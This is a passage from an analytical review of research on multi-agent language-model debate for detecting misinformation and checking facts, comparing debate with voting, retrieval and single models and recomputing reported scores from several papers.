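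The choice of debating model made little difference to TED's score. On the English data, TED scored 0.803 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.794 with Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.787 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.790 with Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Llama model scored only 0.003 higher than the smaller one, despite being almost nine times its size. In both TED and Debate-to-Detect, the score depended more on the component that read the debate than on the models that took part in it.

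Liu and colleagues present the debate report as an explanation that users can inspect, which BERT cannot offer. But the verdict comes from the Analysis Agent, not the report, and the agent's reasons are as hidden as those of any other classifier. In their example, the report favours the team defending the article because of the detail, tone and style of the debate, which show debating skill but are only weak grounds for believing the news.

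### Dividing up the comments

*Breaking Event Rumor Detection via Stance-Separated Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) gives two debaters different comments from under the same social media post. Such comments are often the only evidence available while a story is breaking. A language model scores each comment from −1 (strongly disputes the post) to 1 (strongly supports it). One debater receives the most supportive comments and the other the most critical ones. Each forms an opinion, and they then debate for up to two rounds. If they still disagree, a judge decides.

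The debaters can change their positions, unlike those in Debate-to-Detect. Their instructions also depend on whether the post states a fact or expresses an opinion. For opinions, they must assess whether the post could damage public trust in the government or public figures. This criterion is unrelated to truth, so a justified complaint about an official could count as a rumour.

With GPT-3.5, the system raised accuracy from 64.3% to 76.5% on English tweets about COVID-19 and from 76.2% to 81.0% on Chinese posts. The best trained detector in the comparison, which had learned from older rumours, reached 73.5% on the tweets and 79.7% on the Chinese posts, but its macro-F1 on the Chinese posts was higher than the debate system's (0.788 against 0.764).

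The gain depended on how the system divided the comments. When Zhang and colleagues split up to forty comments at random between the two debaters, accuracy was only 64.8% in English and 67.4% in Chinese. A single GPT-3.5 with forty random comments and a plain prompt had scored 64.3% and 76.2%. The two debaters therefore did about as well as one model in English and almost nine points worse in Chinese, though the prompts were not identical.

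## When discussion makes the verdict worse

Debate-to-Detect and TruEDebate did better than a single prompted model, but in several other experiments discussion lowered accuracy or did no better than a simple vote. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) examine whether the goals set by the agents' prompts are the cause. In a competitive debate, such as Debate-to-Detect, each agent tries to persuade a judge of its assigned answer. In a consensus-seeking debate, the agents revise their answers until they agree. The researchers propose a collaborative debate, in which the agents still defend different answers but must supply evidence that the other has missed and accept the other's correct points.

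### Why a debate may tell the judge nothing

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a text contains an error. Two agents have each given an answer with reasons, and after reading these the judge puts the odds of an error at 3 to 2, or 60%. In the debate, one agent then points out that a date in the text contradicts the source. If the agent would make this kind of objection twice as often when there is an error as when there is none, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. If it would object just as often either way, the odds stay at 3 to 2. In logarithms,

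log-odds after the debate = log-odds before + l_A + l_B,

where l_A is the logarithm of how many times likelier agent A's messages are if there is an error than if there is none, and l_B is the same for agent B. A message that is equally likely in both cases contributes log 1 = 0. The judge gains only if the messages carry information about the answer.

The argument about competitive debate has three steps.

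1. An ideal judge can always ignore the debate, so holding one can't make that judge worse off.
2. Each debater cares only about winning, and messages cost it nothing. Both may therefore argue with the same force whatever the truth is. The judge then does best to ignore them, and neither debater can gain by changing its message, because the judge isn't listening. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.
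3. Because a debate can end up in this state, competition alone guarantees no improvement.

Giving the judge only the points the agents agree on creates a different problem, because it can leave out relevant evidence. For example, two agents might agree that an article is well written but disagree about whether the minister it quotes had already resigned. The judge would then receive nothing about the resignation, which may decide the verdict. The agreed points are a subset of the full debate, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the debate does, and they may contain less.

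The proofs assume a judge who weighs all evidence perfectly and a limit on how persuasive any message can be. For collaborative debate, they also assume that the debaters try to inform the judge. The results depend mostly on this last assumption, and prompting debaters to be honest does not ensure that they will be. The definitions also use the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the other two kinds, so the ranking, with collaboration first and competition last, partly follows from these definitions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competition can reach a better equilibrium and that two earlier experiments found competitive debate informative.

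The theory also cannot explain why debate would do harm, since hearing arguments never makes an ideal judge less accurate. When accuracy falls, bad arguments must have misled the judge.

### Checking a fact-check

Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of debate on RealMistake, a collection of language model answers in which people have marked the mistakes. In the fact verification part, GPT-4 had checked whether evidence supported the claims in a sentence, and the task in each debate was to determine whether GPT-4's answer contained a mistake. Of the 140 answers in this part, 62.9% contained a mistake.

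The main score is F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The paper reports both F1 and F2, which together are enough to calculate how many mistakes each method caught. The scores fit a test set with 85 mistakes (62.9% of 140 would be 88, so a few items are probably missing). The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, which also acted as the judge, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

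| Fact verification | F2 | Mistakes caught, of 85 | False alarms | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 85.2 | 78 | 40 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 80.6 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Vote without debate | 85.8 | 76 | 27 | 36 |
| Competitive debate | 70.0 | 62 | 41 | 64 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.9 | 78 | 36 | 43 |
| Collaborative debate | 87.7 | 81 | 41 | 45 |

Competitive debate did worse than Llama alone, missing 23 mistakes instead of seven and raising no fewer false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini in Llama's place, it caught only 16 of the 85 mistakes. In the transcripts, competing debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, while agents seeking consensus mostly repeated each other. Under the consensus rule, a strong model paired with a weaker one often gave up a correct answer, and the pair performed near the average of the two.

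Collaborative debate had the highest F2 in the table. In ten repeated runs with four pairings of models, it beat competitive debate on fact verification by 12 to 33 points and consensus-seeking debate by one to four. However, F2 gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. A judge that called every answer mistaken would score about 89 on this task, and collaborative debate's best result with any pairing was 89.4. Averaged over all three parts of RealMistake, calling every answer mistaken would score higher than every debate in the paper.

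Collaboration looks worse when measured by the number of wrong verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 alone made ten fewer errors than the collaborative debate it took part in, and a vote without debate made nine fewer. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama debated and GPT-4o-mini judged, competitive debate gave 55 wrong verdicts and missed many mistakes, while collaborative debate gave 53 and raised many false alarms. Someone mainly worried about missed mistakes would prefer collaborative debate, but flagging everything would have served them about as well.

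The same problem affects the comparison at equal token use. Using about 14,700 tokens per item, collaborative debate had a higher F2 than 14 independent samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. Voting over samples from both models levelled off at an average F2 of about 82, while collaborative debate reached 86. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from combining what different models know, not from extra computation. That may be right, but a majority vote roughly keeps the models' original threshold for flagging an answer. Flagging an answer whenever any sample did would raise recall without using more tokens, and would be a fairer baseline because F2 favours recall.

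Competitive debate was also at a disadvantage in the main comparison. It ran on every item, so one side often had to attack an answer that both models had accepted, whereas collaborative debate ran only when the two models' first answers differed. When the researchers let competitive debate skip items on which the first answers agreed, its score rose but stayed below that of collaborative debate.

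Debate seems to need two different models. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, the F2 score on fact verification was 78.9 for collaborative debate and 66.7 for competitive debate, compared with 82.8 for a single copy. This result raises doubts about systems like ChatEval and Debate-to-Detect, whose agents are all copies of one model, although Debate-to-Detect clearly beat a single prompt.

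### MADISSE: opening positions as a cut-off

A study of summaries shows the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms more clearly. A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it, and language models often miss unfaithful ones because the text reads well. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with MADISSE, a debate system that uses four copies of Llama 3 70B as agents. Before the discussion starts, the program adds an opening message in each agent's name. Two of these messages call the summary faithful and two call it unfaithful, regardless of how the agents would have judged it. The agents then argue for up to three rounds and may change their verdicts. If they still disagree, further copies of the model read the arguments and vote.

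The table shows the results on MeetingBank, a set of 98 unfaithful and 168 faithful meeting summaries. The number of wrong verdicts is calculated from the two error rates.

| MeetingBank | Missed errors | False alarms | Wrong verdicts, of 266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 57.14% | 6.55% | 67 |
| Debate without assigned positions | 58.16% | 3.58% | 63 |
| MADISSE | 26.50% | 25.00% | 68 |
| Three separate MADISSE debates, all agents vote | 29.59% | 12.43% | 50 |

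MADISSE missed less than half as many unfaithful summaries as the single prompt, but it raised almost four times as many false alarms and made about the same number of errors overall. Koupaee and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries that a judge gets right. It rose from 68.2% to 75.1%, although the error rates in the table imply 74.3%. MADISSE does better on this measure than on total errors because unfaithful summaries are the smaller group, so each one counts for more.

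A standard measure from signal detection theory helps to separate better judgement from a moved cut-off. If H is the share of unfaithful summaries that a judge catches and F is its false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If the judge's suspicion of faithful and unfaithful summaries follows two normal curves with equal spread, moving the cut-off changes H and F but leaves d′ the same. On MeetingBank, d′ is 1.33 for the single prompt and 1.30 for MADISSE. By this measure, the assigned positions made the system more suspicious without making it any better at telling the two kinds of summary apart. Debate without assigned positions comes to 1.60, and the three separate debates to 1.69. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2, so these gains are plausible but not firm.

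Koupaee and colleagues' own test of different mixes of opening positions supports the same conclusion. On summaries of media interviews, three debates with two agents on each side missed 44.8% of the errors and raised false alarms on 14.0% of the faithful summaries. Adding a fifth agent that started from "unfaithful" lowered the share of missed errors to 37.1% but raised the false alarm rate to 23.3%. When the fifth agent started from "faithful" instead, the debates missed 71.6% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4.0% of the faithful summaries. Changing the mix of positions thus trades missed errors against false alarms. Asking one model for a score from 0 to 100 and adjusting the cutoff would allow a similar trade-off with a single call, and Pelrine and colleagues had already shown how much the choice of cutoff matters.

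The researchers suggest that some of the false alarms arise because agents with a position to defend object to superficial things such as missing context or omitted details. They also attribute some to ambiguity. Linguists marked 131 of 770 MeetingBank sentences as having more than one reasonable reading, and MADISSE's false alarm rate fell when the researchers removed these. A model that read the agents' arguments reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% at spotting ambiguity, compared with 59.3% for one that had only a list of ambiguity types. For political claims with missing context, flagging ambiguity could be a better use of debate than forcing a verdict.

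A majority vote can't correct a bias that all the answers share. With GPT-4o-mini on MeetingBank, the majority of 40 independent answers had a balanced accuracy of 68.6%, slightly below the 69.3% of a single answer. MADISSE, which assigns positions to its agents, reached 74.4%. Assigning positions can counter a shared bias, although lowering the threshold for the vote might have done the same.

### One agent with a false passage

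Agents can also mislead each other without being prompted to win or agree, because one of them has read something false. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, from June 2026, measures how far such an error spreads. In the main experiment, three copies of a model debated a question after one, two or all three of them had received a short passage supporting a wrong answer. The researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three independent copies, the same number of which had seen the passage. The comparison matters because a group with one misled member would look robust even if its members never spoke.

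For example, suppose a copy without the passage is right 80% of the time and a misled copy 30%. If they answer independently, a majority of three is right 74% of the time with one misled copy and 43% with two. The first figure is only six points below 80% because the two copies without the passage can outvote the misled one, even though no copy has corrected another.

The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on questions about facts, common sense and moral judgement. When a false passage had misled one agent, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. With two or three misled agents, debate was up to 24 points better for GLM and GPT-OSS, but Llama benefited in only some of these cases. Debate can help here because an agent with the right answer can sometimes persuade a misled majority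 that would always outvote it without discussion. When no agent had seen a false passage, debate and voting were almost always indistinguishable.

The misled agent disagreed with the others far more often than other dissenters did, so it had more chances to change their answers. When agents disagreed with it, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's.

Agents who disagreed with the misled agent later adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted. If the misled agent speaks first, the others have presumably read its answer before giving their own, so those who still disagree have already rejected it once. The study's consensus rule also favors the last speaker, because it takes that agent's answer as the group's. With one misled agent,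 voting beat this rule on the moral questions by 6 to 13 points, mostly because of debates in which the misled agent spoke last. A designer can avoid this problem by using a vote or changing the order.

Telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable also helped. When all three agents were misled, this one-sentence warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points, and it did no measurable harm when the information was true. Adding a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote did not help, probably because the agents had already settled on their answers.

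These debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and the votes 900 to 4,800, so debate with one misled agent did not beat voting despite using about ten times as many tokens. The tasks were not news verification, however. The researchers also used only passages that two other models had confirmed to be misleading, so a passage from an ordinary web search will usually do less damage. The closest case in fact-checking is a panel whose members receive different search results, one of which is wrong.

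### Debate against a vote

If a debate ends in a vote, its gain over a single model could come from the discussion or from having several voters. To separate the two, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a vote of five agents before any discussion with the result of a full debate. They used seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In the debates shown here, every agent reads all the others' answers.

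| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.738 | 0.693 |
| Debate, five rounds | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| Vote of five agents, no debate | 0.769 | 0.724 |

Voting did better than debate with both models, although it took only five model calls per question and two rounds of debate took 15. More rounds of debate lowered the score, which is consistent with ChatEval, where extra turns didn't help. Much of the gap with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where debate reduced accuracy from 81% to 76% and voting raised it to 99%. On the other six sets, two rounds of debate and voting were nearly equal with Qwen (0.734 and 0.732), but voting still led by 2.5 points with Llama. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain that others have credited to debate, and these figures seem to support that.

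They also offer a mathematical explanation. Each agent's belief can be pictured as an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. In a round of debate, it sees five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five new balls are for the right answer, so the urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular debate may move toward the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays at 60%, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

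Debate can be worse than a vote because it makes the agents' answers more alike. A vote among five agents that are each right 60% of the time is useful as long as their errors differ. If they talk until they agree, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote at the end adds nothing.

The calculation assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, and that the agent counts every answer equally, however good the argument for it. The second assumption rules out the main way debate could help, which is that agents recognise a sound argument when they read one. The model is therefore more useful as a description of agents that only count answers than as a proof that debate can't work. Choi and colleagues did find that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, so their agents may have been doing little more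 than counting answers.

Newer experiments with matched budgets have mostly found the same. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tests 23 small models in three-round debates among three agents. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, and on common-sense questions the vote was 2.3 points better. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares debate and self-consistency at 980 combinations of settings with equal token budgets. Self-consistency matched or beat debate at 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead at only 0.5%. The gap was widest with small budgets, since debating agents use part of their tokens to read one another's responses, and it almost disappeared with large ones.

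*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slightly better result for debate, which beat voting by a little on average. The margin was small because debate corrected many wrong answers but spoiled nearly as many right ones. It would be useful to know in advance which questions debate will correct, but the researchers did not find a way to tell.

Talking to others may not even be better than thinking again alone. *The Cost of Consensus* includes a comparison on difficult exam questions.

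| Accuracy (%) | Qwen | Ministral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.3 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| One agent, prompted to work carefully and verify | 66.7 | 70.0 | 46.7 |
| Agents revising their own answers alone | 66.7 | 65.3 | 47.7 |
| Debate | 60.7 | 62.0 | 45.0 |

Debate came last among the three more elaborate methods with every model. With Qwen, it used about 17,400 tokens per question, compared with 619 for the single careful agent. The careful prompt is also worded differently, so its result may reflect better instructions as well as longer reasoning.

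Most of these experiments use small models and exam-style questions, so their results may not fully apply to news. Many arithmetic errors are random slips, which voting removes effectively. Errors about recent news may more often occur because all copies of the model lack the same knowledge, so voting may have less of an advantage over debate. Debate can't supply that knowledge either, and on Weibo21 standard debate barely improved on one model criticising its own answer.

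### What the defenders of debate reply

Some researchers accept the martingale result but argue that its conditions describe bad debates. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which a debate can beat the initial majority vote. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents respond to one another. Experiments are needed to determine which assumptions fit a given group of models.

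*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes starting with more varied answers, so that the right one is more likely to be among them, and having agents state their confidence and giving confident answers more weight. In the urn example, suppose the right answers are confident enough to count double. The three right answers then add six balls and the two wrong ones add two, so 12 of the 18 balls, or 67%, are right. The expected belief now rises with each round. But this works only if confident answers are more likely to be right. If a model confidently recalls something false, the same rule will push the group toward the error. This is a serious concern for judges of news, because GPT-3.5's arguments from remembered facts were among its least reliable, and the CANDY benchmark found even GPT-4o overconfident.

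Training may help agents make better use of criticism. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models on debates so that their answers improve after they read a critique. This training also breaks the martingale. The paper's theory predicts that the benefit will shrink with every round, because there is less left to correct and the agents' answers become more alike. Short debates are therefore the most promising, even for trained agents.

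Choi and colleagues also tried to improve debate by making agents more likely to keep or adopt the majority's answer. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 0.733 to about 0.763, still slightly below the 0.769 from voting without debate. They had more success on medical questions when they gave agents varied roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Debate among these agents reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a vote among them, a difference of about five questions. On mathematics problems, voting remained much more accurate.

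The most common reply is that debaters need to be different models. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, draws on the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that human reasoning evolved to persuade others and evaluate their arguments. On this view, bias is useful in a group because each member searches hard for arguments on one side and the others find the flaws. Pecher attributes debate's inconsistent results to experiments that used large, similar and cooperative agents, and reports that debate among suitably varied models significantly improved performance on question sets.

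Independent evidence also supports the point about variety. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical ones. Chen and colleagues found that different models often make different mistakes, so a judge that always picked the correct model would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. As with the oracle built from GPT-3.5 and BERT, this figure exaggerates what a real judge could gain. But a vote among different models also benefits from their variety, without any discussion. The vote between Llama and DeepSeek-R1 produced fewer wrong verdicts on fact verification than any of their debates.

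Pecher wants more rivalry between debaters, while Chen and colleagues found that rivalry lowered accuracy and that asking debaters to cooperate gave a higher F2. The disagreement may be small, since cooperative debaters also defend opposite answers and look for flaws in each other's arguments. The practical difference is whether a debater may concede a point. To test the effect of allowing concessions separately, researchers would need prompts that differ only in this respect, the same models on both sides and a judge with a fixed cut-off.

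## How much comes from evidence and how much from debate

In most of the debates described so far, the models relied on what they had learned in training. When a system also searches for outside evidence, its score reflects both the added evidence and the debate. Separating the two effects requires scoring the same model on the same test alone, with retrieval, with debate, and with both, but few papers report all four scores.

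### MAD-Sherlock: does the picture fit the caption?

*MAD-Sherlock* (Lakara, Channing and colleagues, 2025) reports all four for a common kind of misinformation, a genuine photograph with a misleading caption. Its main dataset, NewsCLIPpings, contains pairs of pictures and captions from four large news organisations, including the BBC and the Guardian. In half of the pairs, the dataset's makers replaced the picture with a similar one from another story.

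The system works as follows.

1. Software runs a reverse image search, takes the top three web pages on which the picture appears, and has a small language model summarise their text.
2. Each agent, a copy of GPT-4o, sees the picture, the caption and the summary. It decides independently whether the pair is misinformation and gives its reasons. The prompt tells it to look for watermarks, flags, landmarks and dates.
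3. Each agent then reads another agent's argument, introduced with "This is what I think", and must either agree or point out errors. The prompt warns against agreeing without good reasons, and the agents believe they are debating a human.
4. The debate ends when the agents agree, or after three rounds.

Nobody assigns the agents sides, so an agent can change its position. In one example, the picture shows a banner against the blacklisting of union members, and the caption describes a protest at a London railway site. The retrieved articles cover blacklisting on that railway project, and the agents correctly conclude that the caption fits the picture.

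The last two columns of the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

| GPT-4o on NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy | Misleading pairs missed, per 1,000 | Genuine pairs flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.7% | – | – |
| Retrieval, no debate | 86.0% | 44 | 236 |
| Debate, no retrieval | 90.2% | 99 | 97 |
| Both | 90.8% | 10 | 168 |

The contribution of each part depends on which one comes first. Retrieval adds 15.3 points to the single model but only 0.6 to the debate. Debate adds 19.5 points to the single model and 4.8 to a model that already has retrieval. Averaging over the two orders, a standard way to divide a joint gain, gives

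retrieval: (15.3 + 0.6) / 2 ≈ 8 points

debate: (19.5 + 4.8) / 2 ≈ 12 points

out of a total of 20.1. The two parts overlap heavily, since either one alone achieves most of the gain.

Accuracy probably understates what retrieval adds to debate, because retrieval also made the agents more likely to flag any pair as misleading. They missed far fewer misleading pairs but wrongly flagged many more genuine ones. The measure d′, which captures how well the agents distinguish the two kinds of pair regardless of their cut-off for flagging, is 2.6 for debate alone and 3.3 for debate with retrieval. If the usual assumptions behind d′ hold, adding retrieval to debate would raise accuracy at the best cut-off from about 90% to about 95%.

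The contribution of debate is more doubtful. On Weibo21, standard debate barely improved on one model criticising its own answer, so the 19.5-point gain in Lakara and colleagues' study is surprising. Part of it may come from the prompt, because the debaters had detailed instructions on what to look for and the single model apparently had a simpler question. The study doesn't report how accurate the agents were before they read one another's answers, which would have shown how much the discussion itself changed. The 4.8 points that debate adds to retrieval are a safer estimate, though part of that gain could also come from having several opinions.

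Retrieval helped LLaVA, a weaker open model that processes images, more than it helped GPT-4o, raising LLaVA's debate score from 77.1% to 86.2%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o needed the search less because it already had more world knowledge. On VERITE, a dataset designed so that neither the picture nor the caption alone is enough to determine the answer, retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's debate only from 84.8% to 85.2%.

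### Debating only when the articles disagree

A system for health claims uses the evidence to decide whether to hold a debate at all. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, first have GPT-4o write five search queries about a claim and collect ten articles. For each article *a*, the model then determines three things:

- r(a), which is 1 if the article covers the claim's main topics and 0 otherwise;
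- w(a), the number of features of a scientific paper that it contains, from 0 to 6, such as an experimental setup, statistical significance and limitations;
- v(a), which is 1 if the article supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it.

The agreement score is the weighted average of the verdicts,

σ = Σ r(a) w(a) v(a) / Σ r(a) w(a).

The system accepts the claim if σ is at least 0.7 and rejects it if σ is −0.7 or lower. Anything in between goes to debate. Suppose two relevant articles with weights 6 and 5 support a claim and one with weight 1 refutes it. Then σ = (6 + 5 − 1) / 12 = 0.83, and the system accepts the claim without a debate. If the opposing article had a weight of 3, σ would be 0.57 and a debate would follow. One side needs at least 85% of the total weight to avoid a debate.

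The weights depend on a paper's form rather than its quality, so a badly run trial with all the usual sections gets full weight.

In the debate, one agent receives passages from the supporting articles and the other from the refuting ones. A judge reads their statements and can request another round, up to a limit of five. Both sides get the same number of articles, which discards useful information. If eight equally weighted articles support a claim and two refute it, σ is 0.6, but each debater gets two articles and the judge may never see the four-to-one ratio.

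The researchers tested the system on claims based on medical abstracts (SciFact, 188 claims), health questions from search engine research (TREC-Health, 113) and everyday health claims (HealthFC, 327). WebAgent and Step-by-Step are earlier systems that also search the web, and in these tests they used the same model and search engine as the new system.

| Macro-F1 | SciFact | TREC-Health | HealthFC |
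|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgent | 80.6 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Step-by-Step, as reported | 87.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Agreement score only | 85.5 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Agreement score, then debate | 83.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Share of claims settled without debate | 64.9% | 50.1% | 58.1% |

Debate raised the score by 8.1 points on HealthFC and 3.1 on TREC-Health but lowered it by 2.4 on SciFact. Only the HealthFC difference is large enough to take seriously, since the other two amount to about four claims each. Each score is also the best of three runs.

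Step-by-Step's reported scores are close to the two-stage system's, but they don't seem to be macro averages. Its precision of 69.9 and recall of 95.1 on TREC-Health correspond to accepting 58 of the 61 true claims and 25 of the 52 false ones, which would give a macro-F1 of only about 73. The same calculation gives about 81 on SciFact and 68 on HealthFC, so the two-stage system probably beat Step-by-Step on all three datasets, and by wider margins than reported.

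The agreement score settled about 59% of the claims without a debate, and these were the easier ones, with macro-F1 between 84 and 92. A full debate takes up to 17 model calls, on top of at least 12 for finding and rating the articles. If every debate used all 17, debating only the disputed claims would save roughly a third of the total calls compared with debating every claim. The researchers did not test a version that debates every claim, so it is unknown how skipping the other debates affects accuracy.

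On HealthFC, the whole improvement came from the disputed claims. A rough calculation from the overall scores and the settled-claim scores suggests that debate raised macro-F1 on disputed claims from about 61 to 80. But debate was also the first step in which a model compared the passages with each other, since the agreement score only adds up one-word verdicts. A single model that read the same passages might have done as well, but the researchers did not test this.

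### ZoFia: bad searches can be worse than none

In ZoFia, two agents debate the reports of a linguist agent, a domain expert agent and a claim verifier agent until a judge agent can reach a verdict. All the agents are copies of DeepSeek-V3. Wu and colleagues tested the system on GossipCop articles without retrieval and, separately, without debate.

| GossipCop | F1 for fake items |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, plain prompt | 28.1 |
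| DeepSeek-V3, chain-of-thought | 43.3 |
| Single agent with web search | 47.3 |
| ZoFia without retrieval | 58.2 |
| ZoFia without debate | 59.2 |
| ZoFia | 61.2 |

Retrieval added three points and debate added two. Neither explains much of the 33-point lead over the plain prompt, most of which must come from the rest of the system, including the separate analyses. Differences this small are also uncertain. Removing the expert lowered F1 to 57.3, but removing both the expert and the linguist lowered it only to 58.9, which suggests chance alone can move the score by a point or two.

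The choice of search terms mattered more. ZoFia searches for the names most central to the article. When the researchers chose keywords by a standard word-frequency method instead, F1 fell by about nine points, to below the score with no retrieval. Searching for whole sentences tended to find pages that repeated the article, and the agents took the repetition as confirmation. To reduce this risk, ZoFia excludes news pages from its web search. This seems a serious drawback, since a news report could also be the best evidence against a false story.

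ED2D also gained only a few points from its Wikipedia passages. But these systems used short summaries and general background, and evidence about the exact claim can make a much larger difference.

### Single models on PolitiFact's claims

Newer models still make many mistakes when they judge fact-checked claims without evidence. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 800 PolitiFact claims in October 2026, mainly to find out whether a poster's job affects the verdict. When the models had no information about the poster, their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 in between.

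These scores are low for a fairly easy test. The claims come from LIAR, so PolitiFact published its verdicts long before the models' training cutoffs, and the researchers left out the half-true and mostly false claims. But the models had no web search, and their reasoning was off or set low. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also labelled about 70% of the true claims false, so a different threshold for calling a claim false might improve their verdicts considerably. GPT-4 in 2023 had instead tended to rate statements as truer than they were.

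DeVerna and colleagues measured how much reasoning, web search and curated evidence each add. For the curated evidence, they had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles. Software then gave the model being tested the six summaries most similar to the claim. The table shows macro-F1 on all six PolitiFact grades.

| Model | Alone | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
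| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Reasoning helped only a little. Three of the four reasoning models beat an ordinary model from the same company, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth did slightly worse.

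Web search made a large difference for OpenAI's models and none for Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may hardly have used search. Users can't assume that a model has looked anything up just because search is switched on.

The summaries raised almost every model's score to about 0.9, and DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their experiment can't establish this, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was almost always among the six, so a model only had to recognise it and copy the verdict, though Llama 3.2 3B often failed to do so.

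Some of the remaining errors were about which label to give a false claim. GPT-4o with both search and summaries missed about 300 of the 821 claims rated Pants on Fire. It probably rated most of them False, which would account for well over half of its errors. Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 PolitiFact's article without its verdict, and their test is better evidence that models can use a good source.

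### When search finds the fact-check

Web search can lead a model to copy in the same way. If a fact-checker has already published an article titled "No, Lisbon has not banned bicycles", a search for the claim will probably find it, and the model can repeat its verdict. This is useful to someone who wants to know about Lisbon, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a claim that nobody has checked yet.

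GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Overall accuracy is

s × a + (1 − s) × b,

where *s* is the share of answers with such a link, *a* is the accuracy of those answers and *b* is the accuracy of the rest. With an overall accuracy of 77%, *b* must be at least (0.77 − 0.46) / 0.54, or 57%, even if every linked answer was right. That is still twice the 27% that GPT-4o achieved without search. But some of the other answers may also have relied on PolitiFact without linking to it, or on another organisation's check of the same claim. Accuracy on unchecked claims could therefore be well below 57%.

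Removing fact-checking sites from the search results solves only part of the problem, because other pages may also reveal later developments. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again. A model that judges one of the 2020 posts today can use pages written since then. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured this effect on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with web evidence. They removed pages from fact-checking sites and estimated when the remaining pages were published. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, then judged 2,513 claims using different sets of evidence.

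| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Only pages dated on or before the day of the claim | 78.2% |
| All pages | 84.4% |

About two-thirds of the gain from evidence disappeared when the model could use only the earlier pages. Much of this loss occurred because the model had no evidence at all for 54% of the claims, as Lu and Setiawan found no page that they could date to before the claim. For the other claims, the later pages added 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

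On QuanTemp++, a similar dataset in which few pages were published after the claim, the additional pages made no difference, so the size of the problem depends on how the evidence was collected. Lu and Setiawan also cite earlier work showing that search engines' date filters let some later pages through, so setting a date limit isn't enough.

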